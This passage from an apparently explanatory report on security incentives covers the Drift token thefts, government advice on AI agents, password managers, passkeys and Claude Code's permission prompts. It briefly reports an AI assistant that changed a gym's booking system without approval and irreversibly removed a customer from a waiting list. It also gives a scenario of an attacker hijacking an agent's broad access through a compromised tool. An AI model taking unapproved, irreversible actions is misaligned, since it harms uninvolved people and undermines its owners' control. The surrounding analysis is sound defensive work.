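Others were further removed from the decision to give the agent access. AppFolio sells software to real-estate businesses. In *Incident Notification*, a letter to Iowa's attorney general, AppFolio's lawyer Hoffman (2025) wrote that a thief had reached the company's customer records through Salesloft from 8 August. In a letter to Maine, AppFolio (2025) said the records may have contained the names and Social Security numbers of 148 residents, though it couldn't identify which records the thief had received. Caulder (2025), in *Salesloft, AppFolio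 Face Class Action Over Data Breach*, reports a proposed lawsuit alleging that the breach exposed more than 72,000 people who had dealt with AppFolio's customers.

A tenant whose landlord used AppFolio didn't choose AppFolio, or Salesloft, which AppFolio chose. The tenant probably had never heard of Drift and could do nothing to restrict it, and can't easily change a Social Security number once a thief has it. PLANSPONSOR's *OneDigital Latest to Warn Clients of Salesforce Data Breach* reports a similar case, in which an investment adviser warned that the theft had exposed data on up to 28,414 people.

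These notices give no total in money, so nobody can calculate the private share, *s*, from them. For the companies that made the connection, *s* was clearly below 100%. Lawsuits may raise it, but only if the victims can show what they lost and who was responsible.

### Why security reviews missed it

Many of these companies had gone through a formal process, unlike staff who use AI without permission. Curry told CyberScoop that Drift's maker had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds or thousands of others. A questionnaire can establish that a supplier has a policy for storing credentials, but it is much less useful for finding out whether the supplier follows it or whether an intruder is already in the supplier's systems. Salesloft's investigation traced suspicious activity back to 22 March 2025, more than four months before the thefts from customers. A company that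 reviewed Drift that spring could have received honest answers from people who didn't know about the intruder.

Drift's buyers also faced the lemons problem, since they could compare features and setup time far more easily than they could judge how well each supplier protected its tokens. Salesloft's current website lists independent audits, annual penetration tests (attempts by hired specialists to break in) and several compliance badges. This evidence helps, but many suppliers can offer it, and buyers can't tell from it how likely a theft is.

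Security vendors were among the victims, so greater expertise wasn't enough to solve this problem. David Bradbury, Okta's security chief, told CyberScoop that software suppliers should prioritize security features as well as features that bring in customers and revenue. Buyers can encourage this by refusing products that lack a particular protection. In Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), he writes that Okta has required a short list of controls from its critical software suppliers since late 2023. Buyers can verify specific controls more easily than a supplier's general standard of security, for example by testing whether an address restriction works.

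Approval also tends to focus more on the supplier than on the connection. Even a careful supplier may lose a token, because no company can remove the risk alone when its security depends on others. But a buyer can limit in advance what a thief could do with the token.

### What governments ask, and what firms report

On 1 May 2026, as CISA (2026) announced, six cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on AI agents. CISA is the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the original document, tells organisations never to grant an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. For now, they should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also asks them to:

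- give each agent the minimum access its task requires, and expand that access in stages;
- replace long-lived credentials with ones that expire when the job is done;
- require human approval for high-impact actions, with people rather than the agent deciding which actions qualify;
- monitor what agents do, and plan for reversing it.

One of the document's scenarios closely resembles the Drift case. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks those permissions only at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments.

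The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks may be easy to misapply. Chatting with website visitors looks harmless, so a company that judged Drift by its task might have approved it without noticing that its token gave access to years of support messages. Applying the rule against broad access would have revealed the problem.

The agencies recommend more than a hundred practices but don't estimate the resources they require. A small firm that tries to follow them all could put its limited effort into scoring each agent's reputation, for example, before it has cancelled its unused tokens. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to an agent, including dropping a low-value process, which could save effort and reduce risk.

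Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* suggests how far practice differs from this advice. The survey covered 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries in March 2026, before the guidance appeared. Of the executives, 92% reported widespread or moderate use of agents in their organisation, but only 53% said it had an established strategy for deploying AI, and 34% said it always applied the same security controls to agents and other automated systems as to people.

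Okta sells software that controls who and what can enter company systems, and it recommends its products on the survey page. It overinterprets the last figure when it says nearly two-thirds of organisations apply weaker controls to agents. An executive who didn't answer "always" may apply the same controls most of the time, or different ones that are just as strict. According to the government guidance, controls designed for people don't always suit agents. Okta's question about use listed Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples of agents, so the 92% may include products that mostly answer questions or suggest code.

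In the same survey, 58% of executives said their organisation had experienced an AI-related security problem or close call in the past year. This figure doesn't measure how often agents cause harm, because it combines real incidents with near misses and covers all kinds of AI. 95% were confident that their organisation could detect AI acting outside its intended scope, but the survey didn't test whether they were right. The survey also found that workers had given AI tools direct access to company systems, including email, cloud storage and customer databases.

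The Australian agency repeated its advice in August 2026, after an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system without approval. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. Like AppFolio's tenants, that customer had no say in what the agent could access.

### What better tokens would have changed

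An expiry date alone might not have stopped the Drift thefts. The Hacker News reports that the thief also took refresh tokens, which can extend access after the first token expires. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week. If it had replaced them between the first entry on 12 August and the main copying of data on 17 August, the thief would have needed a new token. But the intrusion at Salesloft may have continued until early September, so the thief might have obtained one. Credentials that expire after each job suit an agent that runs a monthly report better than a chat agent that must answer visitors at any hour.

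Narrower access would have reduced the loss even if the thief had a working token. An agent that passes visitors' details to a sales team probably doesn't need to read every old support case, and those cases were all that the thief took from Cloudflare. To narrow the access, Cloudflare would have had to find out which records Drift used, test that nothing broke, and repeat some of that work when Drift changed.

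Restricting the token to approved IP addresses stopped the thief at Okta. Okta says in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that this took "significant effort", including moving all employees onto a private network with known addresses. Bradbury told CyberScoop that such restrictions take days or weeks of testing and investigation when they should take a few clicks. Many suppliers don't offer them.

Another option is to bind a token to the program that requested it, so that a copy is useless without a secret key held by that program. This requires less work from each buyer, but the suppliers at both ends have to build it. Neither protection is complete, because an intruder operating inside the supplier's systems may have both the right address and the key.

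Suppose restricting one connection takes 60 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, or $6,000. Without the restriction, there is a 1% chance over the life of the connection of a theft that costs everyone $1 million in total, including 30% borne by the company. The restriction would save the company an expected $3,000, so it refuses, even though the total expected saving of $10,000 exceeds the cost. If the two suppliers reduced the work to one hour, the restriction would cost $100 and the company would accept it. These figures are invented, and a restriction that stops only some thefts would be worth less.

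Despite the publicity around Drift, a similar theft began in late October 2025. Attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, a supplier of customer-management software, and used them to enter companies' Salesforce systems. According to Okta's account of the two incidents, more than 200 organisations' tokens were at risk. Okta again reported no loss, because its existing restrictions also covered Gainsight. Other companies had had about two months to add such restrictions, but would have had to do much of the work by hand.

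## Password managers: protection that arrived with autofill

A password manager is software that stores a person's passwords and fills them in at sign-in. Most can also generate new passwords and copy saved ones to the person's other devices. Some come with a browser, such as Chrome, or with a phone's operating system. Others, such as 1Password and LastPass, are separate products that people install and often pay for.

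A password manager protects people mainly by generating a different random password for each site. Suppose someone uses the same password for a cooking forum, an email account and a shop. Thieves who steal the forum's passwords can try them at mail providers and shops, so this person may lose all three accounts. If each site had a different password, the theft would put only the forum account at risk.

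People can use a password manager's autofill without getting the protection of strong, unique passwords. Someone who saves the same weak password for 30 sites signs in faster, but a theft at any one site still endangers their accounts on the other 29.

Autofill gives some protection against phishing. A password manager normally fills in a password only at the web address where the user saved it, so the form on a fake sign-in page stays empty. The software thus checks the address for users, a task Herley thought took too much effort for them to do. However, a user who remembers the password can still type it into the fake page.

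### What people's real passwords showed

*Better managed than memorized?* (Lyastani, Schilling and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 476 US workers on Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, in August–October 2017. Of these, 170 then kept a Chrome plugin installed for at least four days and signed in to their accounts. The plugin recorded whether each password was typed, pasted or filled in by a manager. It also scored how hard the password was to guess, from 0 to 4, and compared it with the person's other passwords. The researchers received only scrambled versions of the passwords.

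A password counted as reused if it was identical to another of the same person's passwords or shared at least four consecutive characters with one. For example, "Tulip!2016" and "Tulip!2017" would both count.

| How the password reached the form | Sign-ins recorded | Reused, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome filled it in | 949 | Over 80% |
| The person typed it | 590 | About 75% |
| LastPass filled it in | 128 | 47% |
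| The person pasted it | 55 | 22% |

Chrome's manager was the most used and had the worst result. Its password generator was off by default, so for most people Chrome only stored passwords. It offered to save a password after someone opening an account had chosen one, when they had already decided whether to reuse an old one. Most people seem to have kept making up passwords as they always had, although storage could have encouraged them to choose unique ones by removing the need to remember them.

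Passwords that LastPass filled in were also harder to guess, with an average score of 2.8 compared with 2.2 overall. But using a manager was associated with stronger passwords only among people who said they also used a generator. Using a generator helped reduce password reuse regardless of how the password was entered.

The results don't prove that LastPass caused the improvement, because people who install a separate manager may already be more careful. The study's statistical model allowed for differences between people, which reduces this problem. But the same person may still have used LastPass for some accounts and Chrome for others they cared about less.

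Even people who used password generators often reused passwords. The 45 participants who reported using one reused 64% of their passwords, compared with 79% for everyone else. Lyastani and colleagues suggest that many of the reused passwords may have been old ones that people never replaced.

### Whether the tools differed, or the people

Pearman, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Why people (don’t) use password managers effectively*, argued that the tools were only part of the explanation. Of the 30 people they interviewed in Pittsburgh, twelve relied mainly on a manager built into a browser or operating system, seven on one they had installed separately, and nine on no password tool. The other two had unusual arrangements.

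Nine of the 12 people with built-in password managers remembered a prompt offering to save their password, and seven had quickly accepted it. Six gave convenience as a reason for using the tool, and none of the 12 mentioned security. Five of the seven people with separate managers had wanted better security. All seven used random passwords for new accounts, compared with one person with a built-in manager, who had started only after an attacker got into her email and her department store account.

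The paper cautiously concludes that users of built-in managers "may be driven more by convenience", while users of separate ones "appear more driven by security". The researchers chose participants to cover a range of habits, and they struggled to find people without technical backgrounds who used a separate manager. The interviews therefore help describe two kinds of user, but they can't show how common each kind is or whether every user fits one of them.

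If the tools caused the password reuse, adding a generator to the browser should reduce it, but if people's motives did, those who only want to sign in quickly may ignore the generator. The interviews offer some support for the second prediction, because Safari already had a generator, and six participants who used Safari on some of their devices didn't report using the generator. But many of the same convenience-minded people had accepted a prompt to save a password as soon as they saw one, so Pearman and colleagues suspected that a similar prompt to generate a password would work too.

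### When browsers began suggesting passwords

Built-in managers removed several obstacles that had kept people from using separate ones. Most of the interviewees without a separate manager were unwilling to pay for one, and most who would pay set a limit of $5 a month or less. One woman had given up on LastPass because she found it hard to create a master password, the single password that unlocks all the others. People don't have to buy or install a built-in manager, and they often already have an account with the company that makes it.

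Chrome began to roll out a new password generator in autumn 2018. By summer 2019 it suggested generated passwords by default to people who had signed in to the browser and turned on password syncing. With this kind of manager, a person opening an account can accept a random password on the sign-up form with a click, instead of having to think of one that meets the site's rules, type it and remember it. For a new account, the safer option therefore takes less effort (*c* is below zero), so it can appeal to someone who has no interest in security.

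Convenience improves security only when the convenient action also protects the user. The three main uses of a password manager differ in whether they meet this condition.

| What the user does | Effect on effort | Effect on reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the manager fill in an old password | Saves typing and remembering | None |
| Accepts a suggested password for a new account | Saves inventing and remembering one | Prevents it for that account |
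| Replaces old passwords with random ones | Takes several minutes per account | Prevents it for each account changed |

Autofill still matters because few people would accept a password they couldn't remember if they had to type it every time. Autofill makes unique passwords bearable, but it doesn't generate them. Similarly, making Drift easy to connect to Salesforce did nothing to restrict the connection.

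Replacing old passwords is the least convenient of the three. One man Pearman and colleagues interviewed spent at least five hours over about three days changing the passwords for his 40 accounts. Most participants with separate managers changed their passwords gradually instead, and kept some weak or reused ones in the meantime.

The suggested password can cause trouble even for a new account. Some sites reject it because it breaks their rules on length or symbols. A long random password is also tedious to type on a games console or television, where the password manager may not work.

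### Use and reuse in 2025 and 2026

Charnsethikul, Fattepurkar and colleagues surveyed 437 students, faculty and staff at the University of Southern California in September and October 2025 for *Replication*. They found that 94% used a password manager, but only 26% regularly generated passwords with one and 43% never did. Among those who used managers, the median participant had generated passwords on 10% of their accounts. Across all participants, the median share of accounts with unique passwords was 40%. Students reused passwords the most, with a median of 20% of accounts having unique passwords, compared with 70% for faculty.

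The study repeated one from 2021, *Why Users (Don't) Use Password Managers at a Large Educational Institution* by Mayer, Munyendo and colleagues, which found that 77% of 277 people at another US university used a manager. Part of the increase may come from a change in the question. The later survey asked what share of their passwords people kept in each place, so someone with a single password in Chrome counted as a user. Regular use of password generators rose less, from 20% to 26%.

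Charnsethikul and colleagues think people avoid generated passwords mainly because they want ones they can remember. Only 5% of participants used a generator for accounts they used often, and 15% for accounts that needed high security. But 34% used one mostly when a site prompted them to change a password, which fits the idea that a suggestion works best when the person needs a new password anyway.

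The university also gave everyone a free 1Password subscription, a useful test of how much price matters. In the 2021 survey, 71% of people who already used a manager said they would probably take a free one if their university offered it. But only 15% of participants at this university used the subscription. Much of the problem was that only 35% knew about the offer. If everyone using the subscription knew it was free, about four in ten of those who knew had taken it up. As reasons for not using it, 74% agreed that they were satisfied with their current method, 67% that they worried about losing access after leaving the university, and 51% that they thought switching would be difficult.

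A survey of the general public found much lower use of password managers. Communications Security Establishment Canada's *Get Cyber Safe Awareness Tracking Survey* (2026) questioned 2,330 online adults in January 2026, from a panel recruited by random telephone dialling. It found that 35% used a password manager, 32% had a unique password for each account, and 26% reused the same password across several accounts. In a separate category, 38% reported letting a browser or app fill in passwords. Some of them were probably using a built-in manager without thinking of it as one, so the 35% figure may be too low.

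The Canadian report groups autofill with habits that may increase risk, such as writing passwords down. Whether autofill increases risk depends largely on which passwords the browser fills in. Among people who rarely or never used unique passwords, 62% said different passwords were hard to remember. A password manager would solve that problem, and many of these people probably already have one on their phone.

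These surveys don't show how much password reuse the browsers' suggestions have prevented. Both rely on self-reports, whereas the 2017 study measured people's actual passwords and counted partial reuse, so the figures can't be read as a trend.

### The risk of keeping every password in one place

A common objection to password managers is that one theft could expose every password. Several people told Pearman and colleagues that they avoided managers for similar reasons. In 2022 a thief broke into LastPass and copied a database of customer backups.

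According to the UK's data-protection regulator (ICO, 2025), the thief got into an employee's work laptop in August 2022 and took encrypted company credentials. Four senior employees kept the keys for decrypting them in their LastPass vaults, the encrypted stores that hold a user's passwords. The thief then attacked the personal computer of one of the four, through a known flaw in a third-party streaming service, and recorded the employee's master password as they typed it. LastPass had made that password a single point of failure in its own security, because it opened both the employee's personal vault and the business vault, which held the keys to the backup database.

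The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined LastPass £1.2 million over the breach, which affected up to 1.6 million UK users. The thief took names, email addresses, phone numbers and the addresses of websites that customers had stored. The ICO found no evidence that the thief had decrypted customers' passwords, because LastPass encrypted the vaults with master passwords that it never held.

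TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments, reports in *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach* that the thief copied backups of about 30 million LastPass vaults and that attackers later opened some by guessing weak master passwords. A thief with a copy of a vault can keep guessing for years because there is no website to block them after a few wrong guesses. TRM traced more than $35 million in stolen cryptocurrency to these break-ins, including about $7 million in a wave it identified in September 2025.

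LastPass's encryption kept the thief from unlocking the vaults with the company's keys, but it couldn't protect customers whose master passwords were easy to guess. TRM linked the thefts through patterns in the payments, so its $35 million total is an estimate, and it thinks the true figure is higher. That total is at most $1.40 for each of the more than 25 million users TRM considers at risk, but the losses fell on the much smaller number who had stored the keys to their cryptocurrency in a vault.

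The UK's Information Commissioner, John Edwards, still calls password managers "a safe and effective tool" and encourages people to use them. The best argument for his view is that people without a manager may use the same password everywhere, which also puts all their accounts behind one secret and gives that secret to every site they use. A theft at the least careful site can then expose their accounts on the others. This argument is weaker for someone who keeps unique passwords in a notebook at home, since a distant thief can't copy it.

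A password manager's protection also depends on how it encrypts the passwords. heise online's *BSI tests password managers* reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, tested one product, SecureSafe, that encrypted and decrypted passwords only on its maker's servers, so the maker could in theory read them. Customers would have had trouble discovering this, because such a product can fill in forms as well as a safer one.

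Even with good encryption, a separate password manager usually requires its user to remember a master password. The manager can't fill that one in, so the user still has to choose between a password that is easy to remember and one that is hard to guess.

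## Passkeys: a safer sign-in that is also faster

A passkey replaces the password with a credential stored on a device or in an account, which the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The owner doesn't have to invent, remember or type a password for each site, and can't give the credential to a fake site by mistake. Signing in is also usually faster than with a password, so people who care only about saving time might choose passkeys and be better protected as a result. But passwords are still widely used, often on accounts that also have a passkey.

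### How a passkey works

When someone creates a passkey, their device makes two matching keys, which are long numbers. It uses the private key to sign data, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't produce one. Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026), in *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, describe the exchange between the device and the site. Suppose someone adds a passkey to an account at an online shop:

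1. The shop sends the browser its web identity and a challenge, which is a piece of random data.
2. The phone or computer makes a pair of keys for that shop alone. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the shop, which stores it with the account.
3. When the customer next signs in, the shop sends a new challenge.
4. The device asks for a fingerprint, face or PIN, then signs the challenge with the private key.
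5. The shop checks the signature with the public key and opens the account.

The customer only has to respond to the request in step 4. The fingerprint or PIN unlocks the key on the device and doesn't go to the shop. Because the challenge is new each time, a criminal can't record a signature and reuse it.

A password is a secret that the customer shares with the shop and sends at every sign-in. If the customer uses a passkey instead, a thief who breaks into the shop's records finds only public keys, which can't sign anything. The customer's device also makes a different key pair for every site, so people can't reuse passkeys the way they reuse passwords.

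### Why a fake site gains nothing

Suppose an email leads someone to g00gle.com, spelled with two zeros, where criminals have copied Google's sign-in page. If the visitor types a password, the criminals have it. A code sent by text message may not help, because the criminals can ask for that too and pass both to Google before the code expires. Microsoft reports that these relay attacks rose by 146% in a year.

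A passkey for Google won't work on the fake page. The browser checks the page's real address, and the device won't sign a challenge for g00gle.com with a key that belongs to google.com. The criminals also can't get around this by relaying a genuine challenge from Google, because the page requesting the signature still has the wrong address.

With a passkey, software checks the site's address at every sign-in, so the user doesn't have to spend time looking for a fake one. Herley calculated that users who checked addresses for a minute a day would spend about six hours a year on it, far more time than the average user lost to phishing. A password manager's autofill makes a similar check, but a user who trusts the page can still type the password, whereas a passkey user has nothing to type. Permission prompts for AI agents require much more of the user, who has to pick out the dangerous request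 among many harmless ones.

This protection covers only the sign-in. Afterwards, the site gives the browser a session token so the user doesn't have to sign in again on every page. Bhardwaj and Sastry cite research showing that thieves can still steal these tokens. A passkey on the administrator's login wouldn't have stopped the Drift thefts either, because the thief used stolen tokens. An agent that already has a token for its owner's mailbox poses the same problem.

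### How much faster it is

The FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025) combines survey figures from nine companies that had offered passkeys for one to three years, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, PayPal and TikTok. The Alliance is an industry group that develops the passkey standard.

| | Passkeys | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Time per sign-in | 8.5 seconds | 31.2 seconds with traditional multifactor authentication |
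| Successful sign-ins | 93% | 63% with other methods |
| Accounts | 36% had a passkey | 93% could have had one |
| Sign-ins | 26% used a passkey | 74% used something else |

Microsoft found that signing in with a passkey was eight times as fast as using a password with multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, usually a code. It was three times as fast as using a password alone. Passkeys probably save even less time when the browser fills in the password.

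The added effort, *c*, can still be negative. A person who would otherwise enter a password and a code once a week saves 22.7 seconds each time, or about 20 minutes a year. If setting up the passkey takes two minutes, it is worthwhile even for someone who would lose nothing if the account were stolen.

The figures don't isolate the effect of passkeys, because the people and situations differ. Passkey users may have newer phones or sign in more often. Someone on a borrowed computer, or returning to an account after three years, is more likely to use a password and also more likely to have trouble with any method. The "other methods" also vary and include one-time codes and buttons such as "Sign in with Google". A better test would offer passkeys to randomly chosen users and compare that whole group, including those who declined, with the users who weren't offered them.

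Microsoft reports a much wider gap in success rates, 98% with passkeys and 32% with passwords, but doesn't explain how it counted attempts. If someone mistypes a password twice before signing in, counting every attempt gives a success rate of 33%. Microsoft may also have counted attackers' guesses, which would lower the password figure further. It says it blocks 7,000 password attacks a second. Passkeys very likely reduce failures, since nobody can forget or mistype one, but the 66-point gap is a poor estimate of how much.

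### How Microsoft got people to enrol

Microsoft added passkeys to its consumer accounts in May 2024, at first as an option in the account settings. *Convincing a billion users to love passkeys* describes the company's later tests. Microsoft expected few people to look for the option, so it began inviting them to create a passkey when they opened an account, after they signed in, or when they reset a password. About 25% of users who saw an invitation responded, five times as many as Microsoft had expected. The settings page accounted for fewer than 1% of enrolments.

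The invitation to create a passkey came when the user was already dealing with a sign-in, and accepting it took little effort. 99% of users who began creating one finished. Browser prompts to save a password had worked much the same way.

Microsoft also tested different wordings of the invitation to create a passkey. About 27% of users clicked when it offered a faster sign-in, about 24% when it offered a more secure one, and fewer when it offered an easier one. Microsoft concluded that speed and security worked almost equally well. Both groups were offered the same product, so someone who creates a passkey to save time gets the same protection against fake sites as someone worried about criminals.

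The test measured clicks by people who had already received an invitation, so it doesn't show that a message about security would persuade anyone to open the settings page. Clicking is also not the same as enrolling, although nearly everyone who started enrolment finished it.

Users could choose "Skip for now" but couldn't refuse for good. Microsoft limited how often it asked and wanted people to see passkeys as the new normal. Some may have enrolled just to stop the invitations. Repeated requests also exhaust the patience of people with a good reason to decline, such as those who share a computer.

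Microsoft stopped listing sign-in options for people who had a passkey and asked them for the passkey instead. It showed everyone else the best method available on their account, then invited them to create a passkey. In the first launch of this design, password use fell by 10% and passkey use rose by 987%, to nearly eleven times its previous level. Both changes are possible if few people had used passkeys before. For example, if 90 of every 100 sign-ins had used a password and one had used a passkey, the new numbers would be 81 and about 11.

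In May 2025 Microsoft made new accounts passwordless by default. *Pushing passkeys forward*, which announced the change, also reports that a simpler sign-in page had reduced password use by more than 20% in experiments. By then, users were registering nearly a million passkeys a day.

However, "passwordless" sign-in includes methods other than passkeys. New users can choose among several methods, and if an existing account has both a password and a one-time code, Microsoft asks for the code. A code avoids the problems of weak and reused passwords, but people can still type it into a fake page. Some of the fall in password use may therefore have done little to prevent phishing.

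### Why it took years

Shamas (2026), the FIDO Alliance's chief marketing officer, recalls that in 2016 there were just over 100 certified products, few deployments and limited support from device and browser makers. Shops had little reason to accept a credential that their customers' phones couldn't create, and while few shops accepted it, phone makers had little reason to offer it. As with the two connected firms, each side's investment was worth more if the other invested too.

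A shared standard reduced this problem, because a site could add support once instead of building a separate system for each brand of phone. But it was of limited use until the largest technology companies built it into their products. Biometric Update's *State of passkeys 2025* (2025) dates the main commitment to May 2022, when Apple, Google and Microsoft backed passkeys that would work across devices, operating systems and browsers. Apple added them to its phones and computers that September.

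People also worried about losing the device that held their passkey. Early passkeys kept the private key on a single phone, computer or security key (a small device that plugs into a computer and costs from $30 to more than $100), so anyone who lost it could be locked out. Büttner and Gruschka (2025), in *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials*, attribute the slow adoption by users and websites to this concern.

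Synchronisation made losing a device less serious. A passkey provider, such as the password manager built into a phone, copies the private key to the owner's other devices, so someone who loses their phone can still sign in from a laptop. Copying the key also creates some risks that a key kept on a single device avoids.

| What happens | Passkey on one device | Synced passkey |
|---|---|---|
| The owner visits a fake site | The passkey won't work there | The passkey won't work there |
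| The owner loses the device | May lose access to the account | Can use another device |
| Malware infects the device | Secure hardware makes the key nearly impossible to copy | Malware may copy the key from memory |
| A thief enters the owner's provider account | The thief finds no passkey there | The thief may get every passkey |

Büttner and Gruschka conclude that the security of synced passkeys depends mainly on the provider. Before copying passkeys to a new device, Google asks for a PIN or the screen lock of a device that already has them. Some other providers ask only for a master password, which brings back the problem that LastPass customers had. Many providers also let people share passkeys or export them to a file. People who share a passkey can't be sure of taking it back, and a criminal might trick someone into sharing one.

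Security experts criticised the change, but a slightly weaker protection can prevent more harm if many more people use it. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 20 would use a passkey that stays on one device and 400 would use a synced one. If the single-device passkey prevents 99% of account thefts and the synced one prevents 90%, the single-device passkey is equivalent to fully protecting about 20 people, and the synced one to fully protecting 360. These figures are invented and leave out the chance that a break-in at a large provider could harm millions of people at once. People with unusually valuable accounts may still be better off with a single-device passkey.

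Users didn't have to pay for this engineering because websites and technology companies had their own reasons to do it. In a survey for FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), 47% of consumers said they were likely to abandon a purchase or sign-in if they forgot their password. Among companies in the 2025 index, the largest reported drop in help-desk incidents involving sign-ins was 81%. A shop that adds passkeys can therefore gain sales and save on support even if its customers would never pay for better security.

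Fraud losses give companies a further reason to offer passkeys. Bhardwaj and Sastry found passkey support on 36.8% of the 847 banking and financial sites they identified, the highest rate among the critical services they examined. They suggest that fraud losses explain why finance and online shopping sites adopted them early, while health and government sites lagged. Some governments have since begun to catch up. In September 2026 the UK started offering passkeys on its shared sign-in for public services, which has more than 23 million users (Jadhav, 2026, *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*).

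### How many people use them

The FIDO Alliance estimated in May 2026 that people were using 5 billion passkeys, though one person can have many. In its survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries who regularly signed in to websites or apps, 75% had turned on a passkey for at least some accounts, and 49% said they used passkeys whenever possible or most of the time.

These figures may be too high, because someone who unlocks a saved password with a fingerprint could easily believe they are using a passkey. In the same survey, 90% of people knew about passkeys, compared with the 57% Biometric Update had reported a year earlier. Awareness may have spread quickly, but a change in the countries surveyed or the question asked could account for part of the rise.

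Figures from actual sign-ins are lower. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an analysis by Dashlane, which sells a password manager, of its users' sign-ins between July 2025 and June 2026. Passkeys accounted for 28% of these users' sign-ins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay. The share of users who stored at least one passkey with Dashlane rose from 40% to 57% in a year. Dashlane users probably care more about security than most people, but they save less time by switching to passkeys because Dashlane already fills in their passwords.

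Many sites still don't offer passkeys. Bhardwaj and Sastry built a program to check for passkey support on the 100,000 most popular websites, based on a March 2025 list. It found support on 11.3% of the sites it scanned. Support was more common on the most popular sites, at 20% of the top 100 and 6.9% of those ranked 50,000 to 100,000. Since people use popular sites more, they encounter passkeys more often than the overall figure suggests.

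The 11.3% includes sites that have no passkeys of their own but let people sign in through Google or another company that supports them. About three-quarters of the supporting sites offered Google sign-in, though some of them also had their own passkeys. But the program missed about 12% of a group of sites already known to support passkeys. Many of the remaining sites have nothing to sign in to. If two-thirds of the sites without passkeys have accounts, about 16% of all sites with accounts supported passkeys.

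Workplaces have also only partly switched to passkeys. In the FIDO Alliance's separate survey of 1,400 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees, 68% said their organisation was testing, introducing or already using passkeys for staff. But 57% said employees most often signed in with a password, usually with a code or an app as well, and only 30% said they most often used a passkey. The report's summary describes the 57% as a share of organisations that had already deployed passkeys, but its detailed results give it as a share of all organisations.

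Lack of knowledge doesn't explain this well. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of security professionals by Okta and the security-key maker Yubico, in which 87% knew about passkeys, yet 43% still used passwords to sign in at work. An employee can't use a passkey if the employer's systems don't accept one. Among organisations in the FIDO Alliance survey that hadn't fully dropped passwords, three main reasons were the most common, at 16% each: the current method seemed good enough, older systems might not be compatible, and restoring access might be difficult.

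### When the old password still works

Most sites that support passkeys keep the password as another way to sign in, so a criminal can still use the password even if the owner signs in with the passkey every day. Microsoft acknowledges that an account with both is still at risk of phishing. A fake page can leave out the passkey option and ask for the password, perhaps claiming that the passkey has stopped working.

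Suppose an account owner has a 1% chance each year of losing the account through its password: 0.6 percentage points from phishing and 0.4 from thieves who try passwords stolen from other sites. The owner adds a passkey but keeps the password. The 0.4 points don't change, because those thieves don't need to trick the owner. The phishing risk may fall, since someone used to signing in with a fingerprint might be suspicious of a page that asks for a password. If that suspicion halves the phishing risk, the total drops from 1% to 0.7%. Removing the password would eliminate both risks, leaving only the risks from the passkey and any other ways into the account.

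The owner gets the faster sign-in immediately, but most of the protection in this example comes only when the password stops working. Deleting the password saves no more time, and the owner may want to keep it as a backup. Autofill left a similar gap, because people could get the convenience without replacing their weak passwords.

Microsoft's default closes this gap for new accounts, since they have no password. People with older accounts have to delete theirs in the account settings, which produced fewer than 1% of passkey enrolments. Millions of people have done so since Microsoft began allowing it in 2022, but the company has more than a billion users. Microsoft expects criminals to concentrate on the accounts that still have passwords, so people who keep theirs may face more attacks.

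A company can instead stop accepting passwords, but few have set a date. Muncaster reports that LY Corporation, which runs Yahoo Japan, plans to require passkeys for the site's users in spring 2027. Dashlane's product chief, Christophe Frenet, wants more companies to require them, or at least make them the default.

Before a company removes the password, it needs another way to help people who have lost all their devices. Synchronisation makes such lockouts rarer, but people can also lose access to their passkey provider. If the company then emails a code or lets support staff reset the account after a few questions, a criminal can try the same route. In the FIDO Alliance survey, 89% of organisations were confident that they could restore access for an employee who had lost a passkey. An employer can ask a manager to confirm who the person is, or have staff register a second device in advance.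 Recovery is harder for a website with millions of customers it has never met. Microsoft says it wants account recovery to resist phishing too.

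## Permission prompts and automatic review in Claude Code

Unlike a passkey, which protects tired and alert users equally, a permission prompt protects only users who read it. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user to approve every command and file change. In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace these prompts with automatic review by a separate model. The company has published unusually detailed figures on both methods, but it has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the product.

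### What users did with the prompts

Anthropic calls automatic review in Claude Code "auto mode". Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company attributes much of these high approval rates to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer more prompts.

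Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous. Someone who reads every request and refuses only those five approves 99.5%, while someone who approves everything without reading approves 100%. To judge how well the prompts work, we need to know what share of dangerous commands people refuse, and the overall approval rate doesn't measure that. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have made fewer unwanted requests by August, and the rate no longer included anyone who had turned the prompts off.

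Users reject 39% of the plans in which Claude Code outlines what it intends to do, but only 3% of its permission requests. A plan gives them one thing to judge, often before the work begins, whereas a permission request usually concerns a single technical command in the middle of a task. The difference suggests that the format of the prompts is part of the problem. However, people can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so they wouldn't necessarily refuse 39% of commands if they read them all.

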